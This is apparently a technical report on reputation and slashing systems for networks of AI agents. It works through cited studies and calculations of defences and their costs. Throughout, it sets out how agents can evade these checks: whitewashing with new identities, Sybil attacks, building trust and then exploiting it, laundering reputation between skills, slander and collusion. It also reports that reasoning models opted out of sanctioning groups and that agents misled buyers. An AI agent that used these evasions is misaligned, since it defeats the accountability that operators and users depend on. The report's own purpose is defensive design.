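Agents may also avoid sanctions by opting out of the system that imposes them. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), agents chose in every round whether to join a group whose members could reward or punish one another at their own expense. According to the summary in *Guardrails Between Agents*, reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, often stayed out and contributed little, while some other models joined and cooperated. If a reputation system is easy to leave, the agents it most needs to deter may therefore leave it.

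Reputation also deters an agent only if others treat it worse after its reputation falls, and the evidence that they do is mixed. In *SODE* (2026), agents cooperated more with partners that had better scores, and this effect was stronger for reasoning models. But in *CoopEval* (2026), information about a partner's past behaviour sustained cooperation much less well than repeated play with the same partner. More detailed histories made cooperation slightly less likely, and agents cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no history. A voting system avoids this uncertainty because the system itself reduces the offender's weight.

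Some experiments did find that sanctions worked. In the market experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, published and enforced rules sharply reduced collusion. The agents saw recent market results, kept notes on their plans and insights from round to round, and didn't know that the game would end after 50 rounds. These conditions favour deterrence because the agents could learn from sanctions and had no known final round to exploit. *Guardrails Between Agents* also cites *Law in Silico*, in which simulated agents committed fewer crimes in one-off decisions when they perceived the punishment as more severe.

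Much of this evidence comes from small or older models, so it doesn't establish how today's strongest models would behave, particularly if their operators trained them to maximise long-term reputation.

### What containment achieves without deterrence

Slashing can still reduce harm if an agent ignores the penalty and never learns from it. In the earlier example, with a 50 percent chance of a penalty and 20 rounds without influence, an agent that manipulates every vote it can would manipulate two votes on average before the system slashes it. Over time, it would manipulate about 2 of every 22 votes, or 9 percent, instead of all of them.

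| Chance of a penalty | Rounds without influence | Share of votes manipulated |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 9% |
| 50% | 5 | 29% |
| 10% | 20 | 33% |

Yang and colleagues observed this kind of containment when they told merchants to lie just enough to avoid the penalty. The merchants misjudged the limit and lied far more, so their ratings collapsed and they lost customers. They still misled 24 to 35 percent of buyers, compared with 52 to 71 percent under a rule that reacted only after complaints had built up past a threshold.

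Limiting how many contributions an agent may submit also helps. Johnson notes that an agent can produce contributions with almost no effort, so a limit forces it to spend more time to do the same harm.

However, containment begins only after the system detects manipulation. If one manipulated vote awards a large contract, slashing afterwards protects later decisions but not that one. Blocking harmful actions in advance avoids this problem, as it did in the simulated town, but a system can't block a vote it doesn't yet recognise as dishonest. For the most valuable decisions, it can instead cap each agent's weight or delay acting on the result until someone has checked it.

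## Escaping penalties through new or multiple identities

A slash cuts the score of one identity, but an operator that can cheaply register another has a reason to abandon the damaged one whenever a newcomer has more influence. This is called whitewashing. A system therefore gains nothing by cutting a score below the one it gives newcomers. With a plain Beta score, newcomers start at 0.5, so if new identities are free, cutting an agent from 0.9 to 0.2 penalizes its operator no more than cutting it to 0.5.

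An agent can also escape escalating penalties by taking a new identity. Under Ye and Steinhardt's escalating rule, an agent with ten valid and ten false reports has a reputation of 0.07, while a new agent starts at 2/3.

The operator's real loss is the smaller of what it would lose by waiting out the penalty and what it would lose by starting again with a new identity. In the earlier deterrence example, an agent that lost influence for 20 rounds missed out on 12.2 rounds' reward. If a new identity gains full influence after five rounds, an operator that starts again loses only 4.3 rounds' reward plus any entry fee. Extending the penalty to 40 rounds, or making it permanent, wouldn't change the loss from starting again.

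*Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* gives the design rule that a new identity must be worth less than a damaged one. The Sporas reputation system follows this rule by starting newcomers at the lowest possible reputation. The paper also notes that harsher reputation losses give participants more reason to abandon their identities, so a system with severe penalties has to treat newcomers worse.

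### Why newcomers must pay their dues

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) worked out how much cooperation players can sustain when anyone can change names for free. In their model, players meet in random pairs each round. Two players who cooperate earn 1 each. A player who cheats a cooperator earns 2 while the cooperator loses 1, and two players who cheat each other earn nothing. After each round, new players replace a fraction α of the existing ones. Everyone can look up the history of every name, but nobody can tell a new player from an old one with a new name.

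Players with permanent names can sustain full cooperation by cheating only those who cheated in the previous round. But if players can change names freely, a cheater can escape this punishment by returning as a newcomer. Friedman and Resnick's solution is for newcomers to "pay their dues" by cooperating with established players, who cheat them in return.

The dues must be just large enough to remove any gain from cheating. Cheating gains a player 1 now, so an established name must be worth at least 1 more than a new one in the next round, after allowing for the chance that the player leaves first. If a tenth of the players leave each round, the gap must be at least 1/0.9, or about 1.11. A public random signal can produce this gap by triggering dues for newcomers in about 58 percent of rounds. A newcomer then earns about −0.05 on average in its first round, compared with 1.06 for an established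 player.

Part of what newcomers lose goes to veterans, but part is wasted, because a meeting in which one player cheats the other produces a total payoff of 1 instead of 2. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, a seminar presentation of the paper, van Deursen says the average payoff falls short of full cooperation by α/(2 − α), where α is the share of players who leave each round. The loss is about 5 percent if a tenth of the players leave each round and 14 percent if a quarter do.

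Friedman and Resnick proved that no equilibrium does much better when the population is large and players occasionally make mistakes. For example, newcomers could pay dues only after a round in which someone cheated. But if each of 1,000 players has a 1 percent chance of cheating by accident, only about 0.004 percent of rounds are free of cheating, so newcomers would almost always pay.

In a voting system, newcomers have little or no weight until they earn a reputation, so the group loses the information in their votes. In the earlier example of seven honest agents, giving one of them no weight raised the error rate from 3 to about 6 percent. The loss is the same whether the agent has no weight because it was wrongly slashed or because it is new. The loss is greater in systems with high turnover, for instance if operators have to register a new identity every time they change an agent's model.

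Distrust can also keep honest newcomers away. Friedman and Resnick describe an online group for parents of premature babies. After the group discovered an impostor, it began checking whether its members were really parents. The suspicion put off some newcomers, and many existing members stopped posting.

### How many newcomers equal one trusted agent

An operator can register more identities without waiting for a penalty, and in a Sybil attack even very low starting weights add up. The table shows how many newcomers it takes to outvote trusted agents with a weight of 0.9 each.

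| Weight of a newcomer | To outvote one trusted agent | To outvote ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 19 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 91 |
| 0.05 | 19 | 181 |
| 0.01 | 91 | 901 |

Johnson states that in the protocol for shared knowledge bases, m new identities add at most about m times the minimum weight. Johnson concedes that this offers limited protection, since a program can create thousands of agents at almost no cost. The protocol also bars newcomers from reviewing, which would keep new identities out of formal votes until an attacker had built a record for each one.

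Under the logarithmic weights described earlier, a new agent with a score of 0.5 has a weight of ln(1) = 0, so new identities add no weight, however many an attacker creates. But one good vote raises an identity's Beta score to 0.67 and its weight to 0.69, so seven identities with one good vote each together outweigh an agent with a score of 0.99.

Multiple identities also weaken penalties that depend on an agent's record. Under Ye and Steinhardt's escalating rule, ten false reports from one agent add up to a penalty of 165. If ten identities file one each, each receives a penalty of 3 and none reaches the second step. Johnson notes that caps on voting weight have the same weakness, because an operator can spread its influence over several identities that each stay below the cap.

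### Which scores can resist false identities

Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no symmetric reputation score computed from a fixed network of ratings or interactions can be Sybil-proof. A score is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of links, not on the agents' names, and Sybil-proof if an agent can't gain reputation by creating more identities.

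An attacker can exploit a symmetric reputation score by creating a fake identity for every agent in the network and copying all the links between them. The score can't distinguish the copy from the original, so the fake version of the most trusted agent gets the same score as the real one.

Reputation scores can resist fake identities by measuring trust from the viewpoint of particular agents. An attacker can create an identity that copies a trusted agent's links but can't make the real agent endorse the copy. Cheng and Friedman showed that some of these asymmetric scores are Sybil-proof and gave conditions under which scores based on paths or flows of trust through the network have this property.

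Fake identities can create extra trust paths, so it matters how the system combines paths. Suppose an honest agent trusts the attacker with a strength of 0.4, the attacker fully trusts ten fake identities, and each of those fully trusts an eleventh. If the system multiplies the strengths along each path and adds up the results, the eleventh identity gets a score of 10 × 0.4 = 4. If the system instead calculates the maximum flow, as if trust were water in pipes, the score is at most 0.4, because all the trust has to pass through the honest agent's link to the attacker.

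Even this isn't enough for a vote, because the system calculates each identity's maximum flow separately. The eleven fake identities each have a maximum flow of 0.4, so together they vote with a weight of 4.4. To limit their combined weight, the system has to make all identities share a single flow. Advogato, an older trust system described in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, sends trust through the network from a trusted starting point in a way that limits how many malicious identities it can accept.

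EigenTrust supplies part of the voting weight in Johnson's protocol. Johnson writes that EigenTrust is Sybil-proof if it starts from trusted agents, whereas *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* classifies it as limited by those agents but not Sybil-proof. A small calculation supports the second view. Suppose each step of EigenTrust returns 10 percent of all trust to the starting agents, and honest agents pass an amount x to an attacker. If the attacker endorses only honest agents, its score is about x. If it creates one fake identity and the two endorse only each other, trust circulates between them, raising the attacker's score to 5.3x and the pair's total to 10x. More fake identities can't raise the total further.

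Two details of Johnson's protocol weaken this ceiling. An agent with no positive interactions passes its trust equally to everyone, so in a network of 100 real and 900 fake identities, the fakes receive 90 percent of it. Every identity also gets a minimum voting weight, however little trust it has. A system therefore can't guarantee every identity a vote and still keep the protection of an asymmetric score.

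### Fake reviewers in the ERC-8004 registries

Public registries for AI agents already show what happens when identities are easy to create. ERC-8004, a standard for such registries on blockchains, launched in January 2026. Anyone can register an agent, and anyone except its owner or authorised operators can rate it. The registries have no voting or slashing, but their ratings are supposed to help agents decide whether to trust agents they don't know.

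*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* examined every registration and rating on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base up to 13 May 2026, about 173,000 agents and 155,000 ratings.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
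| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents left with no valid rating | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The study's figures count agents whose registration files list at least one service, although its abstract calls these services "live". Most other registrations are placeholders, which aren't necessarily malicious. On Base, for example, an account linked to a platform called Nookplot received 6,975 identities and transferred 6,909 of them to separate addresses.

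To find Sybils, the researchers looked at who first sent money to each reviewer's wallet. A new wallet needs money to pay transaction fees, and an operator with many wallets may fund them all from the same place. The researchers traced these payments to their origin and grouped reviewers with a common source, including across blockchains. They excluded funding from smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain).

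A common funding source is evidence of coordination but not proof, because an exchange or platform can fund the wallets of unrelated users. A careful attacker could also escape detection by funding each wallet separately. However, the reviewers' behaviour also suggests coordination. The largest groups worked through long lists of agents and gave similar scores with the same labels, which looks more like automation than independent opinion.

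Among agents that also had unflagged ratings, the flagged ratings had raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9.1 on BNB Smart Chain. The effect was more serious for agents with only flagged ratings, because removing those leaves nothing from which to calculate a score. On BNB Smart Chain, about 45 reviewers produced 96 percent of all ratings.

Manipulation also cost little compared with the money at stake. On all three blockchains, a single top rating could lift the median agent's score above 90 out of 100. On Base, the median agent in the payment data had received $0.70, about 259 times the cost of a rating. If such a registry slashed a reviewer's reputation for a false rating, the reviewer could open a new wallet for little more than the transaction fees.

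Under ERC-8004, an operator whose agent has been slashed could buy an identity with a good record instead of starting as a newcomer, because identities are transferable tokens and ratings stay attached to the identifier. Fortytwo doesn't allow operators to sell reputation, although they could still hand over their keys.

The researchers recommend limiting influence per person or organisation instead of per wallet. The registry would treat reviewers with a common funder as one group, cap the group's influence and bar it from rating agents its funder owns. They also recommend requiring evidence of a real transaction, which at least 98.7 percent of ratings on each blockchain lacked. This would make fake reviews of other people's agents more expensive, but an operator reviewing its own agent would pay itself and lose only the fees.

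### What the defences cost

Whether agents can escape penalties through new or multiple identities depends partly on who runs the system. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three types: systems governed by a single organisation, platforms that several organisations share under agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. An organisation that runs every agent controls how many identities exist. Shared platforms and open environments need some way to make new identities expensive, slow to obtain or traceable.

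| Defence | Cost to honest newcomers | Effect on slashing |
|---|---|---|
| Deposit that a slash forfeits | Money locked up | Makes it bite, up to the deposit |
| Entry fee | The fee | Makes it bite, up to the fee |
| Capability test | Computing time | Mostly slows re-entry |
| Newcomer tier | A period with little influence | Slows re-entry |
| Rate limit on registration | Waiting in a queue | Slows re-entry |
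| Record tied to a legal owner | Paperwork and loss of privacy | Makes it bite, if penalties follow the owner |

Fees and deposits have to deter the richest attacker, which can make them too expensive for everyone else. In Friedman and Resnick's extension of their model, wealthy players may value money at only a hundredth of what poor players do. If a tenth of the players leave each round, the fee has to be about 111 to stop the wealthiest from cheating and returning under a new identity. A poor player can expect to earn only about 10 in total and so would not join.

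A refundable deposit is easier on honest agents, which get their money back when they leave. It has to stay locked long enough for the system to discover misconduct, or an operator could cheat, withdraw the money and return. Deposits also make Sybil attacks more expensive. If each identity requires $10, the 181 newcomers in the earlier table would tie up $1,810. But attackers forfeit this money only if they are caught, and honest operators still need capital to take part.

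**Capability tests** keep out agents that can't do the work, but they don't limit how many identities a capable operator can run. The same model can take Fortytwo's entry tests repeatedly under different names, and the operator pays only for the computing. Honest newcomers have to pay for it too, and unlike a fee, the computing benefits nobody. Tomašev and colleagues propose different entry standards. Agents would need certificates showing that they resist hostile inputs, and authorised overseers would have to be able to stop them safely. These standards would make each agent safer but wouldn't show whether two agents have the same owner.

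Traupman describes how websites have long used CAPTCHAs or small computing tasks to prevent mass registration. A CAPTCHA is useless in an agent network because it is designed to keep programs out, and every legitimate member is a program.

Newcomer tiers delay an attacker only if it registers its replacement identity after being slashed. An operator can instead register spare identities in advance and let them pass through the tier, so that one is ready when the system slashes the identity in use. Johnson therefore calls the waiting time a weak barrier against patient attackers. An honest newcomer still has to wait, and with the discount factor of 0.95 from the earlier example, 20 rounds without influence reduce the total rewards it could expect by about 64 percent.

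A system can make spare identities less useful by requiring activity as well as a waiting period. In Johnson's design, newcomers advance only after enough interactions and with a good enough score, and their work goes into a separate queue on low-stakes topics. The attacker then has to do useful work under every name, which takes more effort than waiting but also gives it a supply of identities with genuine good records.

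**Rate limits** on each identity fail because an operator with ten identities gets ten allowances. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* therefore treats such limits as effective only when identities have a cost. A limit on new registrations works better. If a system admits ten identities a day, an attacker needs at least 19 days to register 181. However, the attacker can also fill the queue and keep honest newcomers out. MagMell, the paper's proposed publishing system, combines its limits with probation and with stakes from existing members who vouch for newcomers.

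**A legally responsible owner** is harder to replace than an identifier. Tomašev and colleagues propose a central directory that links each agent's cryptographic identifier to the verified legal identity of the person or company that owns it. Every agent would need this link to enter the market, including agents created by other agents. After a breach of trust, the market could revoke the agent's credentials and freeze its staked assets.

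A directory that identifies each agent's owner doesn't stop whitewashing by itself, because the owner of a slashed agent may still be able to register another with a clean score. The penalty works only if the new agent inherits it or the owner loses the right to register more agents. To counter Sybil attacks, the system can use the directory to cap the combined weight of each owner's agents. Owners could still set up several companies or pay other people to register for them, so the protection depends on how carefully the directory's operators check who really controls an agent.

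Verified ownership also excludes people who have good reasons to remain anonymous. Friedman and Resnick propose a compromise in which an intermediary gives each person a single pseudonym for each community, and a cryptographic method prevents anyone from linking it to the person's real name. Players who choose a replaceable name instead reveal that they may not intend to stay, so others can refuse to cooperate with them. In the model, this allows as much cooperation as permanent names do. In an agent network, the intermediary would have to issue one pseudonym per operator, since an operator can create as many agents as it likes.

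Penalties that apply to all of an owner's agents also make false positives more harmful. If a company runs 100 agents under one shared score, a wrongful slash against one reduces the influence of the other 99. A system could limit this damage by lowering the shared score only after verdicts against several of the owner's agents, but an attacker could then use up a few identities before the penalty reached the rest.

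## Manipulating the score while keeping one identity

An agent that cannot change its identity can still manipulate its reputation score by choosing when, on which tasks and with whom it behaves well. The score averages conduct over time, tasks and raters, so good conduct in one part of the average can hide misconduct in another.

### Building a record and then exploiting it

An agent can behave well until it has a high score and then use the extra weight to manipulate votes. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) proposes scoring the raters in X's Community Notes programme by how well their ratings track the quality of the notes. The paper acknowledges that an adversary could rate many notes honestly and then exploit the resulting reputation on a few targets. A coordinated group could also shift the quality estimates used to judge everyone else.

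Slashing happens only after the first manipulated vote, so some designs also check each new piece of work, whatever the agent's record. *To trust or not to trust* (2025) describes a system that screens every message between language-model agents and keeps a long-term record of each agent. The paper argues that an agent which has built up trust under false pretences is detected as soon as it deviates. This is true only of misconduct the screening can recognise, and a vote for the wrong contractor may look like any other vote.

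Zhang and colleagues tested this combination on 100 coding problems. In one attack, the malicious agents first built a reputation and then attacked on every task. In another, only some of them attacked at a time. Across eight versions of these attacks, the new design solved 79 to 83 percent of the problems, and the best existing method in each version solved 78 to 82 percent. The new design was ahead in five versions, by one to three problems, level in two and behind in one. Checking current work therefore helped only slightly in this test.

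### Long memory and short memory

How long an agent can exploit a good record depends on how quickly old votes lose weight in its score. The table compares moving averages with two update rates, the λ = 0.1 used earlier and λ = 0.02. The manipulator votes wrongly until its score falls below 0.5, then votes correctly until the score is back at 0.9, and repeats the cycle.

| | λ = 0.1 (short memory) | λ = 0.02 (long memory) |
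|---|---|---|
| Manipulated votes per cycle | 6 | 30 |
| Correct votes needed to recover | 16 | 81 |
| Share of votes manipulated | 27% | 27% |
| Time an honest agent with 80% accuracy spends below 0.7 | 14% | 1% |

When the score updates slowly, an agent's good record offsets 30 manipulated votes in a row. With faster updates, the system detects the manipulation after six votes but restores the agent's standing after 16 correct ones, and it treats bad luck as a decline in reliability much more often. The share of manipulated votes is the same in both cases, because changing the update rate lengthens or shortens every part of the cycle in proportion. Adjusting the update rate alone therefore can't stop an agent from alternating between good and bad conduct.

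*Optimal Windows for Aggregating Ratings in Electronic Marketplaces* studies markets that show the average of a seller's most recent ratings, and suggests how to choose how many ratings to average so that honesty is the best strategy for sellers under the widest range of conditions.

Srivatsa, Xiong and Liu (2005) called such alternation strategic oscillation and designed a defence against it, *TrustGuard*, for peer-to-peer networks. TrustGuard reacts quickly to recent bad behaviour but still counts the long-term record. In a simple version, the score falls at the fast rate and rises at the slow one. The manipulator in the table then needs 82 correct votes after every six bad ones, so it can manipulate only 7 percent of its votes. But an honest agent that is right 80 percent of the time settles at a score of about 0.44, below the level at which the manipulator stops manipulating.

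Keeping both averages and using the lower one is less harsh. The manipulator can then cast seven bad votes in every 46, or 15 percent, while the honest agent's score averages about 0.77 instead of 0.8. Escalating penalties address the same mix of good and bad conduct by punishing each further offence more heavily. None of these methods helps much if a single vote is worth more to the operator than all the others together.

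### Borrowing a record from another skill

An agent can also earn its reputation on easy tasks and use it to get hard ones. A single overall score makes this possible because success at any task counts as evidence about every other. Separate scores for each skill would prevent it, but an agent may have used some skills only once or twice. Designers are therefore tempted to supplement those scores with evidence from related skills.

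Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, studied when such borrowing helps and how attackers can abuse it. Their system assigns tasks rather than counting votes, but a voting system that sets weights by subject would face the same problem. For two related skills, such as operating a phone app and a note-taking app, the estimate of an agent's phone skill is

(P × phone score + β × N × notes score) / (P + β × N),

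where P and N are the numbers of phone and note-taking tasks the agent has attempted, and β sets how much a note-taking task counts as evidence about phone skill. The full formula adds a similar term for every related skill. With β = 0.1, an agent that succeeded in one of two phone tasks and in all 24 note-taking tasks has an estimate of (1 + 2.4) / (2 + 2.4) = 0.77, compared with 0.5 from its phone record alone.

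In simulations with 12 agents and four skills, this borrowing helped most when agents differed a lot, evidence was scarce and the skills were related. With one attempt per skill, borrowing reduced regret from 0.176 to 0.107, where regret is the difference in true skill between the best available agent and the one the system chose. The advantage disappeared as evidence accumulated, and borrowing between unrelated skills made the choices slightly worse.

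Xia and Wang then used published results from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated everyday apps and a program checks the outcome. Fourteen agents had each attempted the same 168 tasks across seven apps. Choosing the best agent for each app gave an average score of 0.784, compared with 0.743 for using the best overall agent on every app. On a harder set of tasks, the gain was only 0.01. Knowing an agent's skill in each subject is therefore somewhat useful in a real group of agents.

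### One success was enough

The attackers in the study could not do phone tasks but could easily take notes. Xia and Wang chose these two skills because honest agents' scores on them had a correlation of 0.86, which would give a designer good reason to let scores on one skill inform the other. They gave the attackers four profiles and set β to 0.1.

| Attacker | Note-taking record | Phone record | Won the phone tasks |
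|---|---|---|---|
| Launderer: one agent with a perfect record on the easy skill | 24 successes | None | Yes |
| Whitewasher: a new identity that sheds a bad record | 8 successes | None | Yes |
| Sybil: the easy record split among up to six identities | 24 successes in total | None | Yes |
| Sleeper: the easy record plus real attempts at the hard skill | 24 successes | Some, including failures | No |

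The launderer raised regret from 0 to 0.94, close to the maximum of 1. It didn't need its 24 successes. For an agent with no phone record, P is zero and the formula becomes

(β × N × notes score) / (β × N) = notes score.

N and β cancel out, so one note-taking success produces the same perfect phone estimate as a thousand. Limiting how much easy work an agent can do therefore doesn't help, and reducing β helps only if it is reduced to zero.

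The sleeper failed because its phone record reflected its actual performance on phone tasks. When β is 0.1, each phone task counts ten times as much as a note-taking task, so one phone failure lowers the estimate for an agent with 24 note-taking successes from 1 to 2.4/3.4 = 0.71. The honest agents did better than 0.71. An attacker that can't do the target task is therefore most dangerous before its first attempt at that task.

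The attack also corrupted the test of whether separate skill scores were worthwhile. Without the attacker, choosing agents by skill improved the result by 0.19. When the system included the launderer's perfect note-taking score in calculating which agent was best overall, choosing by skill appeared to worsen the result by 0.06. A designer who trusted that figure would return to a single overall score, which laundering can exploit even more easily.

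The study calculates which agent gets the tasks from a fixed record, so these results describe a single moment. In a running system, the launderer's first recorded phone failure would end the attack. Its estimate would drop to 0.09 with one note-taking success and to 0.71 with 24, and 0.71 wasn't enough for the sleeper. Ordinary score updates would contain the launderer without a slash, provided the verdict arrives before the system assigns many more tasks.

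### What the defences cost honest agents

Xia and Wang compared four defences. A system that estimated from the data how much to borrow did no better, because the two skills were related among honest agents. A cap on the borrowed evidence also failed. Flagging agents with a perfect record on the easy skill and no record on the target skill identified every attacker without a false positive, but did not change regret unless the system acted on the flag.

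The defence that worked was a gate that prevents an agent from borrowing any credit for a skill until it has attempted at least one task that requires it. The gate reduced the regret caused by the launderer and the whitewasher from 0.94 to 0. It also preserved the 0.19 gain from choosing by skill, but it never applied to an honest agent, because every honest agent in the data had already attempted every app.

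In an open system, the gate would apply to every honest agent that takes up a new skill. The agent would need a trial task, a test question or a customer willing to take a risk, no matter how good its record elsewhere. The study doesn't measure how many good agents would fail to get that first chance. This is probably a small problem for a voting system, which can record and judge an agent's votes on a new subject while giving them no weight.

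An attacker can get past the gate by deliberately attempting one phone task and failing. It then needs 64 note-taking successes, instead of one, to win the phone tasks again. After two failures, 64 successes were not enough, but the formula implies that 128 would offset two failures as well as 64 offset one. The gate therefore increases the number of successes needed for laundering but does not prevent it.

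### Separate scores for separate tasks

A stricter rule is never to count reputation from one type of work toward another. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes giving each agent a separate "reputation card" for each type of work, with more weight on evidence from stricter checks. In the paper's example, one agent has completed 500 debugging tasks with a success rate of 92 percent, confirmed by automated tests. Another has completed only 50 debugging tasks, but also 30 security audits with a success rate of 85 percent, confirmed by experts. For an audit of software that handles $10 million, the system ranks the second agent higher and does not count either agent's debugging record. The paper does not test the framework experimentally.

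Scoring an agent separately in each subject leaves less evidence for each score. An agent that is right 80 percent of the time and has cast 100 votes has an estimated accuracy with a standard error of 4 percentage points. If those votes are split equally across five subjects, each score rests on 20 votes and its standard error is about 9 points. Waiting for more evidence delays giving specialists their proper weight, but without the wait some agents get too much weight by luck.

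Slashing separately in each subject also increases false positives. In the earlier example, a threshold of eight errors in 20 votes slashed an honest agent in 3.2 percent of windows. If the system applies the same rule in five subjects, an honest agent has a 15 percent chance of losing at least one score over one window per subject. Each mistake does less harm, though, because the agent keeps its weight in the other four subjects.

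Whether a penalty in one subject should also lower an agent's scores in others depends on what the agent was found to have done. Poor security work is weak evidence about an agent's debugging, so that penalty should lower only the security score. Proof that the agent sold its vote is evidence about its operator, so it is relevant to every subject. If the system lowers only one score for that too, the operator can keep manipulating votes in other subjects, where the agent's scores are intact.

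### Six kinds of agent in the community memory simulation

The attackers discussed so far manipulate their own behavior. If a system relies on agents to rate one another, attackers can also manipulate what others appear to have done. Chard and colleagues simulated both kinds of manipulation for Cairn, their rating platform, which they describe as a community memory. In each step, an agent chooses a peer, gives it a task, sees whether the answer is right and submits a rating between 0 and 1.

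| Behaviour | Answers | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Always correct | Truthful |
| Faulty | Correct with a fixed probability | Truthful |
| Persistent liar | Always wrong | Truthful |
| Slanderer | Always wrong | 0 for every peer |
| Colluder | Correct only for its own group | 1 inside the group, 0 outside |
| Camouflage | Correct at first, then always wrong | Truthful |

The results are averages over 100 random seeds. In this simulation, Cairn pulled the score of an agent with the equivalent of five recent ratings halfway to 0.5. When ratings were truthful, the final scores of faulty agents differed from their true success rates by only 0.017 on average. Cairn also detected camouflaged agents in 95 percent of cases, and caught the rest when the researchers extended the runs. But these agents were easy to catch because once they started giving wrong answers, they never gave another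 correct one.

As described earlier, the system began to flag nearly all the honest agents once slanderers approached half of the raters, and it stopped detecting colluders once they were no longer a minority. The change is abrupt because honest agents all have about the same average rating, so they fall below the cut-off at about the same time. If 40 percent of raters are slanderers who give an honest agent a 0, and the other 60 percent give it a 1, its average is 0.6. At 55 percent slanderers, the average is 0.45, which is below a cut-off of 0.5.

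Cairn weights a rating by how directly the rater tested the agent, not by the rater's own reputation. If it weighted by reputation, the simulated slanderers' ratings would hardly count, even if they made up 60 percent of raters, because they always answer wrongly and rate one another 0, which would keep their own scores close to zero. The same change would increase colluders' advantage. If 60 percent of agents belong to one group, its members start with an average of 0.6 and the others with 0.4. Weighting ratings by these averages once changes them to 0.69 and 0.31.

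Competent slanderers, who answer correctly but rate every peer 0, are harder to deal with because they receive the same ratings as honest agents. No calculation based only on the ratings agents receive can tell the two apart. The system would also have to judge the ratings that agents give, for example by checking an answer that an agent rated 0.

### Detecting mutual praise

Fortytwo's collusion formula can fail to distinguish agents that collude by praising each other from good agents that respect each other's work, because both leave a similar pattern. Marcianò (2022), in *Accurate Colluding Agents Detection by Reputation Measures*, tries to separate the two cases with three conditions. Two agents are suspect if they trust each other highly, their trust in each other is similar, and everyone else trusts them little.

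Marcianò's worked example has twelve agents, including two pairs of colluders. The colluders in each pair give each other trust values of about 0.9, but each receives a total of only about 0.02 from everyone else. Three honest agents also trust one another highly, at around 0.4, but each receives about 1.5 from agents outside the trio. The first two conditions alone would flag all seven agents, but the third clears the honest trio.

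The method can still wrongly flag a specialist with only one regular customer, because no other agent has had reason to trust that specialist. It also misses colluders that do good work for outsiders and praise each other only when it matters. Chishti and colleagues suggest assigning reviewers at random, which makes such favours difficult to arrange. In a system of 100 agents with five randomly chosen reviewers per contribution, a colluder with one partner would be reviewed by that partner about 5 percent of the time.

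*Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* measures quality with several signals and ranks each participant by their lowest one. Praise from friends therefore helps only if it is the participant's weakest signal, and inflating the others takes additional effort. In simulations, groups lost rank when their members praised one another more than slightly. But the ranking tracked quality less closely among honest participants, since one weak signal can lower a participant's rank even when the others are strong.

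### Unfair negative ratings

An operator can gain by lowering a rival agent's score, especially if a low enough score triggers a slash. The number of false ratings needed depends on how the system combines ratings. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* points out that one rating can move an average to any value if the system doesn't limit the scale. The ERC-8004 registries accept numbers up to 10³⁸ in either direction. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have brought that average to zero.

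Restricting ratings to between 0 and 100 removes this extreme case. If 18 honest ratings average 100, an attacker then needs 18 ratings of zero to halve the average, but only two to lower it to 90. The study recommends using the median, the middle rating, which an attacker can control only with about half of all ratings. It also recommends limiting how much each reviewer contributes, after finding one that had rated the same agent 1,181 times.

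However, the median is a poor basis for slashing because it ignores a minority of accusations, whether they are true or false. If votes count as 1 or 0, an agent that manipulates 40 percent of them still has a median of 1, the same as an honest agent. The system can instead use bad ratings to decide whom to investigate, and slash reputation only after checking the work. That requires evidence, which may be missing. In the scientific publishing simulations, criticism rarely led to a settled verdict for this reason.

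Attackers can also concentrate on a few targets. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) simulated 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters, some of whom coordinated to rate chosen notes falsely. When enough raters did this often enough, they suppressed many of the targeted notes and left other notes largely unaffected. Overall accuracy could therefore look acceptable even though the system failed on the targeted notes.

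### Limiting harm to what an agent has earned

Instead of trying to detect each of these strategies, a system can limit the total damage they do. Resnick and Sami (2008), in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, describe such a method, the influence limiter, for sites that predict which items a user will like:

1. When a rating arrives, the system records how much it changed the prediction.
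2. When the user later rates the item, the system calculates whether that change made the prediction better or worse.
3. It adds improvements to the rater's balance and subtracts harm.
4. It limits the rater's influence on the next item so that the most harm it could do is its balance plus a small allowance, c/n.

Here n is the number of identities an attacker may control, and c is the total damage the designer is willing to accept. If c is 1 and n is 100, a newcomer can increase the total prediction error by at most 0.01. An agent that has reduced the error by 2 can later increase it by up to 2.01, but doing so uses up its influence. Its net effect is therefore to increase the error by at most 0.01, whether it built a record first, alternated between helping and harming, or gave its allies high ratings. Rating honestly is also the best way for a rater to maximize its influence.

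Unlike slashing, this requires no finding of malice and no penalty formula. An agent loses exactly as much influence as the harm it caused justifies. But the guarantee counts all errors equally, so an agent could build up its balance on trivial questions and use it on one that decides a large contract. To prevent this, a voting system would have to weight each error by what was at stake. It would also need the true answers, as the limiter needs each user's own rating.

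The protection puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage because the system ignores part of what they know. Resnick and Sami proved that the information lost per honest rater grows in proportion to the logarithm of n/c, and that no method with the same guarantee can do fundamentally better. The loss grows slowly because each good rating adds more influence when a rater already has more. If each good rating increased a newcomer's influence by half, it would need 12 ratings to grow from 0.01 to 1, and 23 to grow from 0.0001 to 1. Protecting against 10,000 identities instead of 100 would therefore roughly double the number of ratings a newcomer needs.

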